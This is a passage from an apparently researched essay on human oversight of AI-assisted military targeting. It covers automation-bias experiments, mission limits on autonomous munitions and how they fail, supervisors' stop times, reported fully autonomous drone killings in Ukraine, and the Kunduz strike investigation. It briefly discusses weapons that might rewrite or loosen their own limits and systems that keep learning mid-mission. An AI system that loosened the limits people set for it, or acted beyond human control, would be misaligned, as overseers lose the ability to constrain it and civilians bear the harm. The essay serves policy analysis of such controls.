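*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments closest to a targeting decision. Participants, first in a laboratory and then online, briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, said which it was, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot or an animated figure then gave its opinion, which participants did not know was random, and they could change their minds. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than guessing. Whether the robot was physically in the room made no difference, and participants trusted a more human-looking figure only slightly more.

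The images were deliberately hard to remember, so participants had good reason to be unsure and to welcome a second opinion, though they had no reason to think this one was worth having.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Horowitz is the former official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09.) Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew more. A one-day introduction to AI could therefore make military reviewers worse at checking targets.

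*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) reports an experiment on time pressure. Haduong and Smith recruited 302 American crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task at which people are right about 55 per cent of the time. For each of 24 reviews, participants made a judgment, saw an AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. The AI was wrong about half the reviews. In one condition, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They rushed, taking about 20 seconds on average, and became worse at telling good advice from bad, though overall accuracy fell only slightly. One participant admitted that they "just went with" the AI's decision when they were being timed.

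Penalising mistakes did not help much either. When Haduong and Smith deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer, participants spent 40 per cent longer on their first judgement, but their accuracy hardly changed. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment with 52 online participants, found that people relied on wrong AI advice more when the stakes were higher. The sample is small and the effect modest, so this is weak evidence that higher stakes make people perform worse. But both results count against the idea that officers will check targets carefully simply because lives depend on it.

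People do resist machines on some questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants who received a robot's advice often questioned its moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. This can be reconciled with the other experiments, because someone may refuse to let a computer decide whether five deaths are acceptable but still believe it when it labels a truck as a missile launcher. The field study also relied on participants' descriptions of their own reasoning, whereas Holbrook and colleagues measured whether people changed their answers.

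### Whether volunteers stand in for officers

Few of these participants had ever checked a target. Haduong and Smith expect experts to behave differently, because expertise affects how people look for information and can reduce the effects of stress. Intelligence officers also know what a missile launcher looks like, whereas people generally know little about spotting fake hotel reviews.

But other differences suggest that officers may check less carefully than the people in the hotel experiment. The AI in that experiment was wrong half the time. Software that is right nine times in ten gives its users much more reason to stop checking, and officers may use it for twelve hours a day under a superior who wants results. There is also direct evidence from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions they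 believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 per cent for inexperienced ones. Expertise helped a good deal, but the very experienced radiologists were still wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

The experiments show that people over-rely on machines in many settings, and officers probably do too. But the experiments don't measure d for any real targeting cell. The 30 per cent in the example above is an assumption, and the true figure could be 10 or 80.

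### Green's criticism and what improves review

Ben Green doubts that people can do the checking that oversight policies expect of them. He warns that the promise of oversight can legitimise a flawed system and shift the blame onto the reviewer. He would move the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and then show with evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan.

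Military officials use human approval in the way Green describes. Cooper answered concerns about AI by saying that humans make the final decisions, but he gave no evidence of how well those humans check proposed targets. One reply to Green is that oversight can be improved, and limited evidence supports this.

Haduong and Smith's results suggest that deadlines do harm, and they cite work in which slowing down people who over-relied on AI improved their performance. But in their own study, participants who chose to take longer gained little, so more time helps only if reviewers have something to do with it.

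**Independent information** is probably the most valuable improvement, because a reviewer cannot tell that a record is out of date just by studying it more closely. The reviewer needs a source that the software did not use, such as a new satellite image or an analyst who knows the area. Maven's single screen for everything is very convenient, but it could lead officers to stop looking elsewhere. The United States has also cut back a programme meant to supply independent information. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration in 2025 ended a strategy that called for real-time maps of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before attacks. Current and former officials told her the strategy would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year.

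*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for instance by requiring them to decide first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, though participants liked them least. However, Holbrook's participants also judged first, and most still deferred to the AI. When the officer and the software disagree, it might be better to send the target to another person with fresh evidence than to ask the officer to reconsider. The officer's unaided judgement also has to be sound, and working with AI may impair it. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they no longer had its help. Reviewers should therefore practise regularly on cases that the software has not assessed.

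Under paragraph 103 of the AI Convention's commentary, reviewers should have the authority to refuse, as well as competence and training. Formal authority isn't enough if they must justify a refusal in writing but can approve with a click. The Cove suggests a script of five questions for the legal officer, beginning with whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI" and ending with what the officer would ask with ten more seconds. It also proposes a second authority for strikes with a high risk to civilians. In its scenario, though, the commander has ninety seconds in all and the legal officer has thirty, which is barely enough time to read the questions aloud.

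An army could test whether any of this works. In airport security, software already inserts fake images of weapons among the real X-rays, and supervisors record how many the staff spot. In a military exercise, instructors could plant 100 wrong targets among 1,000 and count how many the reviewers stop. Lawyers reviewing the system could require the results, broken down by type of error, before clearing the software. This requirement would meet much of Green's demand. Without such results, an army has no basis for presenting officers' approval as a safeguard.

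But Green's argument doesn't justify removing the reviewers. If an army will use the software anyway, stopping 30 wrong attacks is far better than stopping none. His argument matters earlier, when officials decide whether to adopt the software and count on reviewers to make an inaccurate system acceptable.

### Whether the machine should decide instead

Some conclude from the same evidence that people are the weak part of the system. If software misidentified 20 objects in 1,000 and analysts misidentified 160, analysts who always followed their own judgement would increase errors eightfold. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This tended to happen where the AI was better than the people, apparently because they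 could not tell when to overrule it.

Nobody has shown publicly that targeting software is accurate enough to replace human judgment. Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Those figures are old, and image recognition has improved enormously since, so Maven may well be better than the analysts by now. But the Brennan Center observes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested, and an army that wants to remove people from the decision should have to publish evidence that its software is accurate.

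The accuracy argument is strongest when a question has a correct answer that someone can check later, such as whether an object was a missile launcher. It is much weaker for whether a man belongs to an armed group, because the army may never find out, and software trained on the army's past guesses will learn the mistakes in them. It does not apply to whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive, because that isn't a question of accuracy.

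Errors also have unequal consequences. An officer who wrongly refuses a target may leave an enemy launcher intact, and soldiers or civilians may die as a result, but the army can often look again and strike an hour later, whereas a wrongful strike cannot be undone. It can therefore make sense to keep a reviewer who is less accurate than the machine, at least when there is time for review.

Better software could instead check people's work. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than humans. That ability would be just as useful for finding reasons not to attack. Software could compare the latest satellite image of every site on a target list with the image on file, and send back any site where a wall, a playground or a new entrance had appeared. Such a check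 might have saved the school in Minab. The software's mistakes would mostly cause the army some delay, as long as officers did not start to assume that every site it failed to flag was safe to bomb.

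## Limits set in advance and the power to stop the system

Officers can reject a wrong target only if they see it before the attack. When a munition searches for targets out of radio contact, nobody sees what it has found, so civilians' safety depends on what people decided before launch. They can limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, which are the four limits in the December 2025 draft from Geneva. If a radio link still works, someone may also be able to stop the weapon after launch.

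The commander of the radar raid discussed earlier set all four limits, including the rectangular area the munitions search. Nobody approves each radar as a target, so much depends on whether those limits work.

### How the limits work and fail

| Limit | How the weapon applies it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Software compares sensor readings with a stored profile and attacks only above a set level of confidence | A protected object resembles the profile, or fog, dirt or glare distorts the reading |
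| Area | Software compares the weapon's estimated position with a stored boundary | The enemy sends false position signals, or the estimate drifts |
| Duration | A timer disarms or destroys the weapon | The fuse or the self-destruct charge doesn't work |
| Number of engagements | A counter blocks further attacks | Weapons that share a quota lose contact with each other |

Limiting the type of target also means choosing how confident the software must be before it attacks. Suppose an area contains 10 missile launchers and 1,000 lorries. At a low confidence threshold, the software finds 9 launchers but mistakes 10 lorries for launchers, so more than half of its attacks would hit lorries. At a higher threshold, it finds 6 launchers and mistakes one lorry for a launcher. Whoever picks the threshold decides how many lorry drivers to put at risk, even if that person is an engineer who thinks of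 it as a technical setting.

An area limit depends on accurate position data. Satellite navigation signals are weak, and an enemy can jam or imitate them. If false signals shift a drone's estimated position by three kilometres, it may attack a village outside the permitted area while its software still places it inside. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes a partial solution in which software matches roads, rivers and other features in the drone's camera images to stored satellite images. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a similar technique in the 1980s. Matching works less well over snow or uniform fields, and in places that shelling has changed since the satellite images were taken.

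A careful planner would leave a margin for error in the drone's position. If that position may be wrong by 500 metres, the boundary in the software should lie at least 500 metres inside the real one. The software must check the target's position as well as the drone's, because a drone inside the boundary can detect a lorry well outside it.

Time limits are simpler, since clocks are reliable and an empty battery ends most missions anyway. But when the time runs out, the munition still carries its explosive. It can fly back, disarm itself and crash, or explode away from people. If the fuse fails, a live warhead may be left in a field where a civilian could find it.

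A munition that destroys itself on impact can attack only once, so the number launched limits the number of attacks. A group of reusable drones is harder to limit. If six drones may make three attacks between them and the enemy jams their radios, no drone can detect whether the others have already used up the quota. Planners can avoid this by dividing the quota among the drones before launch, though they will then miss some targets. At the September talks that the United Nations transcribed, Norway's delegate called a cap on engagements "very practical", because the weapon would need some kind of new authorisation once it reached the cap.

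All four limits lose their value if the system can rewrite them. Engineers can store them where the targeting software can read but not change them. They can also give control of the warhead to a separate, simple circuit that independently checks the position, clock and count. These measures protect against faulty targeting software, but not against an officer who types in the wrong coordinates. They also don't help if the software keeps learning during the mission, because it could gradually start to classify milk tankers as missile launchers without any change to the stored setting.

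Israel's delegate objected to a draft rule that only a human could execute or authorise changes to a system's limits, because a system can make lawful updates within constraints people have already set. The objection is fair when the system shortens its mission or removes a type of target, but much weaker when it adds targets or enlarges the area. A rule that let a weapon tighten its own limits but never loosen them would meet most of Israel's concern.

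### The time a supervisor needs

A supervisor can stop an attack only if they can notice the problem, judge it and send the order before the weapon can no longer turn away. Suppose a munition starts its dive 1,500 metres from the target, flies at 50 metres per second and can still turn away at 200 metres. The supervisor then has 26 seconds to stop it. They might need 5 seconds to notice the dive, 12 to recognise a bus beside the target and 4 to press the button and get the signal through, for a total of 21 seconds.

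An operator supervising one munition has 5 seconds to spare. If two munitions begin their dives together, the operator spends 21 seconds on one and has 5 left for the other. Adding munitions therefore weakens supervision even if the equipment works perfectly.

The supervisor also needs a communications link to the weapon, and planners must decide in advance what the weapon does if that link is lost. If it aborts its attack whenever it loses contact, the enemy can defeat it by jamming the link, so armies have a military reason to let it continue. But the supervisor then cannot stop it in the conditions where the enemy is most active. A compromise is to let the weapon continue only against a target that a person has already chosen, and to make it abort if it loses track of that target.

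### Air defence at sea

Armed forces have long accepted supervision on the loop for air defence because missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to usefully examine each one. A ship's radar may first detect a sea-skimming missile at about 25 kilometres, as it comes over the horizon. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives about 83 seconds later. A close-in gun that can hit it only in the last 1,500 metres has 5 seconds. Once the captain has switched on the automatic mode, the supervisor's job is therefore to switch it off if a friendly aircraft comes near.

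Such supervision depends on the supervisor knowing what is in the air. On the night of 21 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It is a well-documented case of people failing to stop a mistaken attack, although the captain, not an automatic system, decided to shoot. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, the crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected. The other, fired within about a minute, narrowly missed a second jet.

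The strike group's lawyer noticed that a supposed enemy cruise missile carried the marking of a friendly aircraft. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the officer responsible gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The system that identifies friendly aircraft was not working, and the sailors on duty did not know it. The Navy later found related software faults on other ships.

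A stop button would have made little difference to a captain who believed that a cruise missile was approaching. Automatic fire might not have helped either, since it would have relied on the same faulty identification. A display warning that "friendly aircraft identification is down" might have helped more, because the crew would have known that their information about nearby aircraft was unreliable.

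### Drones in Ukraine

Jamming is the main reason pilots in Ukraine lose control of drones before impact. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, describe drones that lock onto the image of a target and keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. A pilot with the call sign Mex said that without this help he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Trench Art, a military news site, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range explosive drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

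With final guidance of this kind, a person still reviews the target, but only until the link breaks. If a family walks up to the vehicle ten seconds later, nobody can call off the drone. The software may also move the aim. Mex said it had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles and would adjust to a car if he placed his marker during the approach. This is useful when the marker is slightly off, but dangerous if an ambulance is parked beside the intended car.

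Pilots can sometimes keep control of a drone despite radio jamming by steering it through a fibre-optic cable that trails behind it. The cable limits range and can snag, so it won't suit every attack. But where a cable would work, jamming is a poor reason to give up the power to stop the attack.

Other drones apparently go further and choose the target themselves. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think the drone was fully autonomous. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas, and transmitted no radio signals. Inside them, investigators found small Nvidia computers with stored images of the terrain and code that showed what kinds of target the system could recognise. The experts believe an operator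 programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the drone itself picks out a target such as a propane tank.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The evidence comes from officials in Ukraine, which is a party to the war. The Times reporters saw and photographed similar computers in two other wrecks, but their article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

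If the experts are right, the drone had limits on its destination and probably on the types of target it could attack, but neither protected the victims. The operator had sent it to a place where customers were likely to be. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering fragments. So which target the software chose may have mattered less than where the operator sent the drone. A pilot watching through the camera could perhaps have turned it away, but it had no antenna through which anyone could control it.

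Ukraine's position is unclear. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, says that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. The former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said, according to Meduza, that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from attacks in these tests had come to light by late August. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own.

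An earlier exception may have occurred in mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that ten drones cut their communications near Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that "everything it sees will be killed". If that is literally true, the drones had almost no limit on the type of target, and civilians and surrendering soldiers were protected only if they were outside the area the drones searched.

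### How an advance judgement goes stale

Limits on area and time matter because a commander's information gets older from the moment of launch. Suppose a commander has good evidence that an area is empty of civilians. Afterwards, civilians enter it at an average rate of r per hour, each independently of the others. The chance that nobody has entered after T hours is e^(−rT), so the chance that at least one person has entered is

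1 − e^(−rT).

With r = 0.2, one person enters every five hours on average. The table compares this quiet area with one where people arrive ten times as often.

| Time since the commander's judgement | r = 0.2 per hour | r = 2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3% | 28% |
| 30 minutes | 10% | 63% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 98% |
| 6 hours | 70% | Over 99% |

These figures are illustrative, and no army seems to have published real ones. The formula assumes a constant rate, but roads are busier at some hours, families travel together, and fighting nearby can send a whole village onto the road at once. An army using the formula would need to estimate r for each place and hour.

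The formula also gives the probability that at least one person has entered the area, which is different from the probability of killing someone. Visitors leave, so if each stays for half an hour, the chance that somebody is in the quiet area at any given moment remains about 10 per cent, even after six hours. The weapon must also strike close enough to hurt that person.

Still, the calculation can help to set a time limit. If the commander accepts at most a 5 per cent chance that anyone has entered, the weapon may operate in the quiet area for about 15 minutes. An officer can restart that period only after studying new footage and seeing nobody, because pressing "renew" without new information does not reduce the chance that someone has entered.

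The calculation also shows a difference between the two kinds of drone in Ukraine. If a pilot locks onto a target in the quiet area and the link fails 30 seconds before impact, the chance that someone enters the area before impact is below 0.2 per cent. At a petrol station where 20 customers arrive every hour, the chance that someone arrives within 30 seconds is about 15 per cent, and within half an hour it is almost certain that someone will. No practical time limit would make it safe to attack the petrol station based on an earlier assessment that it was empty.

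### Is war too fast for review?

Supporters of autonomy argue that machines fight too quickly for people to review each target. If one side's drones attack within a second and the other's wait 20 seconds for an officer's approval, the slower side may lose the fight. Small Wars Journal warns that commanders may come to see removing the human as necessary in practice, even without formal approval. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority.

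Speed is a convincing reason in missile defence because the enemy decides when the missile arrives, and a ship that waits too long gets hit. The targets have a recognisable speed and course, and often few civilians are nearby. People can therefore make a reasonably good judgement in advance, although the Gettysburg case shows that even here they need working identification systems.

The case for speed is weakest in planned attacks on people, which also have the greatest need for a fresh judgement. The attacker usually chooses when such an attack begins, so if an officer needs five minutes to check whether a man is a fighter, the army can normally wait. The man may get away, but the delay will not necessarily cause deaths on the army's own side. A fresh judgement is needed because a man, unlike a missile, can surrender, and this would change his status.

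Some attacks fall in between. A mobile rocket launcher may fire and drive away within five minutes, which still leaves time for a short check if a reviewer is ready. Soldiers whose position is about to be overrun may have only seconds, so they have a better claim to automatic help. That is a reason to allow a supervised defensive weapon around their position for a few minutes, but it gives little support for a drone that searches a town for people all afternoon.

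Many claims about speed are actually about the number of targets or about jamming. An army with too many proposed targets to check can assign more reviewers or attack fewer targets. Jamming can cut the link during a slow attack as easily as during a fast one. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was a fixed target, so the people who sent the drones could have taken as long as they liked to decide whether to attack it.

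## Review after force has been used

A review after a wrong attack cannot reverse a killing, but it can lead to compensation for the victim's family and punishment for whoever was at fault. It can also help people improve the system so that the mistake is less likely to happen again.

### When later review is enough

Whether a decision needs a human check in advance depends mainly on how much of the harm a later review could undo, how much would be lost by waiting, and whether the affected person can contest the decision.

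| Decision | Can a later review undo the harm? | What does waiting cost? | Can the person contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a benefit | Mostly, with back pay | Little | Yes |
| Arresting someone on a face match | Partly, by release and compensation | The suspect may escape | Yes, but only from custody |
| A planned strike on a suspected fighter | No | Usually little | No |
| Shooting down a missile near a ship | No, if it turns out to be an airliner | Perhaps the ship | No |

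A rough calculation helps with the first two questions. Suppose software wrongly harms people in a share e of cases, a reviewer would catch a share d of those errors, and L is the part of the harm that no later remedy can undo. Checking in advance then prevents lasting harm of

e × d × L

per case on average, and it is worth doing if this exceeds the cost of the check and the delay. If software wrongly refuses 5 per cent of claims, caseworkers would catch 60 per cent of those errors, and a claimant who later wins back pay has still lost £100 in overdraft fees, each check prevents £3 of lasting harm. If a check costs £10, it is better to spend the money on a good appeals process. But if a typical claimant has no savings and loses £5,000 by being evicted, each check prevents £150 of lasting harm. So even a benefit decision can need review in advance.

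A life is worth more than a few minutes of an officer's time. The missile is different because waiting may also lead to deaths, so people have to rely on limits set beforehand and an investigation afterwards.

Appeals also depend on somebody complaining. A claimant notices when payments stop, but someone who has been killed cannot complain, and their relatives may never learn that software was involved. The state therefore has to start the inquiry itself.

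### The duties to investigate

Since *McCann*, the Strasbourg court has held that the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires an effective official investigation when state agents kill someone, although the article does not mention investigations. Lawyers call this duty the procedural side of the right. Under the Minnesota Protocol, a United Nations guide to investigating potentially unlawful deaths, revised by experts in 2016, investigations should be prompt, thorough, independent, impartial and transparent. Investigators should examine the chain of command and policy failures as well as the person who fired. The Protocol is not a treaty, but courts and UN bodies use it as a standard.

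In war, a death does not by itself suggest a crime, so the duties are narrower. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for and prosecute people suspected of the gravest violations. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, states must also investigate all war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces. Under Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, commanders must report violations and, where appropriate, begin disciplinary or criminal proceedings. Under the Minnesota Protocol, after an attack that seems to have caused casualties, the army should establish the facts, including how accurate the targeting was. If there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime, the state must investigate fully.

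Software could keep an army from suspecting that its attack was unlawful. If the software wrongly labels a man as a militant and an officer confirms the label, the army's file will describe a lawful attack. Unless somebody later checks who the man was, the army will see no reason to investigate.

### The Kunduz airstrike

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) is one of the most detailed court reviews of an inquiry into a commander's targeting decision. On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers in northern Afghanistan. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base near Kunduz, and the fighters enlisted villagers to siphon off fuel.

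The German commander, whom the judgment calls Colonel K., relied mainly on infrared video from aircraft, which showed people as dots of heat, and on an informant who reported by telephone that they were all insurgents. To get American jets, K. declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy, though they were not. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd, but K. refused. At 1.49 a.m. the pilots dropped two 500-pound bombs.

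Abdul Hanan's sons, aged twelve and eight, were among the dead. Nobody has established how many people died. German prosecutors thought about fifty people had probably been killed or injured, most of them fighters, while Just Security's *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights* refers to around a hundred civilian casualties.

The federal prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010. The relevant war crime required K. to have known that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm, and the prosecutor believed K.'s account that he had expected none. The prosecutor also ruled out murder because the attack was, in the prosecutor's view, lawful under international humanitarian law.

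Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the investigation, so the Court did not have to decide whether the bombing was lawful. It asked whether the inquiry could establish the facts, determine whether the force was justified, and lead to those responsible being identified and, if appropriate, punished. The state has a duty to take reasonable steps to achieve this, and an inquiry can satisfy that duty without ending in a prosecution. The Court also expects investigators to examine how an operation was planned where necessary.

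The judges unanimously found the German inquiry adequate. They relied on several things:

- Investigators had immediately secured the radio recordings and thermal images, which nobody could tamper with.
- The prosecutor had questioned K. and the other soldiers at the command post, including the captain who dealt with the informant.
- He had established that K. checked with the informant at least seven times, that the informant had been reliable before, and that his account matched the video.
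- Military experts from several countries had reported on the strike, and the prosecutor used their report to decide whether K. could have taken further precautions.

In the Court's view, the prosecutor did not need to interview Hanan or the pilots, because their testimony could not have shown what K. believed. For the same reason, he did not need an exact count of the civilian dead, though a proper inquiry would normally require one.

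The recordings also made up for serious flaws in the investigation. K. had taken part in some of the early interviews about his own order, which the judges said he should not have done. Soldiers under his command were the first investigators to reach the site, and by then local people had removed the bodies. But the judges saw no realistic risk that any of this had contaminated the decisive evidence.

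Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) calls the finding unconvincing. *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021), by the Berlin human rights organisation ECCHR, also calls the result disappointing but stresses that the Court confirmed Germany's duty to investigate, which matters for other military operations abroad.

The judgment is defensible if the only question is whether K. committed a crime. The NATO-led force's rules of engagement protected civilians more than the law did, but the prosecutor treated any breach of them as irrelevant to that question. An inquiry can satisfy Article 2 without asking why a false report of enemy contact was enough to get the jets, or how far a commander should trust a single informant, but an army that wants to prevent the next such strike would have to ask both.

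### If software had proposed the target

Suppose software had replaced the informant and labelled the dots "armed group, 94 per cent". K.'s seven checks had some value because the crowd could have changed during the night, but running the same software seven times on the same image would add nothing. Investigators would therefore need to know what data the software had and what the officer did besides read its output.

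| Record | What it would help to establish | Closest equivalent at Kunduz |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs: video, signals and files | Whether the data or the software was at fault | The thermal images |
| The model version and its settings | Whether lawyers had cleared this version, and how it performs in tests | The informant's past reliability |
| The result and the confidence shown to the officer | Whether the display overstated the evidence | What the captain passed on to K. |
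| Time spent on the review, and other sources consulted | Whether the officer had a real chance to find an error | The radio recordings and the soldiers' testimony |
| Who approved the target, and under what orders | Who was responsible for which part of the decision | K.'s order |

Software is easier to investigate than an informant in one respect, because investigators who have the original inputs and the exact version can run it again. They can also test it on many similar scenes. They lose this advantage if engineers overwrite the old version during an update. Investigators also need the original output, because some models produce different outputs from the same input. If the system includes a language model, an explanation it generates afterwards is poor evidence of why it produced its original output.

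Records from many decisions can reveal poor checking even if each approval looks normal by itself. Suppose 10 per cent of a system's proposals are wrong. An officer who catches 30 per cent of the errors should reject about 3 proposals in 100. If errors occur independently, the chance that such an officer would reject none of 100 is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 per cent. An officer who approved all 100 was therefore probably catching fewer than 30 per cent of the errors. If the log also shows how long each review took, investigators would not have to depend on anonymous testimony for evidence of rushed reviews, such as the 20 seconds or so per target that officers described for Lavender.

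The army should store these records where the unit under investigation cannot alter them. At Kunduz, secure recordings limited the damage from K.'s involvement. By contrast, after the American strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, Central Command could not tell whether algorithms had helped find the target.

### Which rules require such records

No international rule seems to require armies to keep all five kinds of record. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS directed states to have mechanisms for investigating incidents, but it did not list any records for them to keep. During the September session, Human Rights Watch asked states to keep the July draft's requirements that autonomous weapons be traceable and explainable.

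According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the chair announced cuts on 3 September to a paragraph near the end of the text, apparently the one on investigations. He said it now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". When he presented the adopted report the following week, he mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability but not traceability, according to the UN transcript of that session. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the final report does not fully reflect the progress made in the talks.

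National rules on military systems are not much firmer. The United States Senate's June draft contains record-keeping rules, but they are not law. They concern autonomous weapons, so they might not cover software that only proposes targets to officers.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific for police. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. For most remote biometric identification, the logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. The Act does not expressly require a record of how long the verifier spent checking the match. These duties and the other high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027.

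Under Article 26, users of a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. This minimum may be too short. Hanan filed his criminal complaint and asked for the investigation file more than seven months after the bombing. Prosecutors can preserve evidence once they open a case, but if the family's complaint starts the inquiry, the police may already have deleted the logs.

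### Secrecy and the right to a remedy

Hanan's lawyer asked for the file on 12 April 2010. The prosecutor closed the case four days later without hearing Hanan, and in September granted access only to the file's unclassified parts. The lawyer received a redacted version of the decision in October. Hanan then asked a court to order charges. The court dismissed his application, partly because he had not discussed the evidence thoroughly enough, and complained that it could not tell which documents he had been able to see.

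The European Court of Human Rights accepted these limits. Relatives must have the access they need to protect their legitimate interests, but Article 2 gives them no automatic right to see sensitive material. A parliamentary inquiry had also provided public scrutiny.

If software had been involved, the family would face further secrecy. The army might classify the system's error rates, and the supplier might call the model a trade secret. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learns what the software looks for can imitate or avoid it. But a family cannot contest the software's role in a decision if nobody tells them it was involved.

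Article 14 of the AI Convention requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from the use of AI, to the extent that their existing international obligations require remedies. States must document relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights, and give it to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for people to contest a decision that a system made or substantially informed. People must also be able to complain to a competent authority. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report adds that public interest organisations may sometimes be able to complain, which would help when the victim is dead.

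These duties would suit an inquiry into a police shooting, but the Explanatory Report allows exceptions for public order and security. The Convention would not apply to a strike like the one in Kunduz, because it excludes national defence.

A reasonable compromise would be to let a judge or independent expert with security clearance examine the full logs. That person could tell the family whether software proposed the target, how reliable it was in tests, what the reviewer checked and what went wrong, without revealing how to deceive the system. Article 14's reference to authorised bodies would permit this.

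Compensation can also depend on the state's goodwill. Germany paid 5,000 dollars for each of 91 dead and eleven injured people, voluntarily and without admitting liability. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Hanan v. Germany*, the Federal Court of Justice rejected Hanan's claim for compensation on 6 October 2016. A state could instead agree in advance to compensate civilians whom its targeting software misidentified, without requiring proof of fault. Families would not have to win a dispute about a classified model, but they would still need the state to admit that the software made the error.

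### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that even a perfect inquiry may find nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article of the same name. He argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could know enough about what would happen and had enough control over it. The maker and operator of a machine that keeps learning from experience may be unable to predict or control what it does, so he thought it would be unfair to hold either responsible.

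Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered:

1. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the weapon might do such things, or could not have predicted it.
2. The commander who sent the weapon is not fairly to blame if it chose the target for reasons that nobody could predict or control.
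3. The weapon itself cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow concludes that it is unethical to use such weapons.

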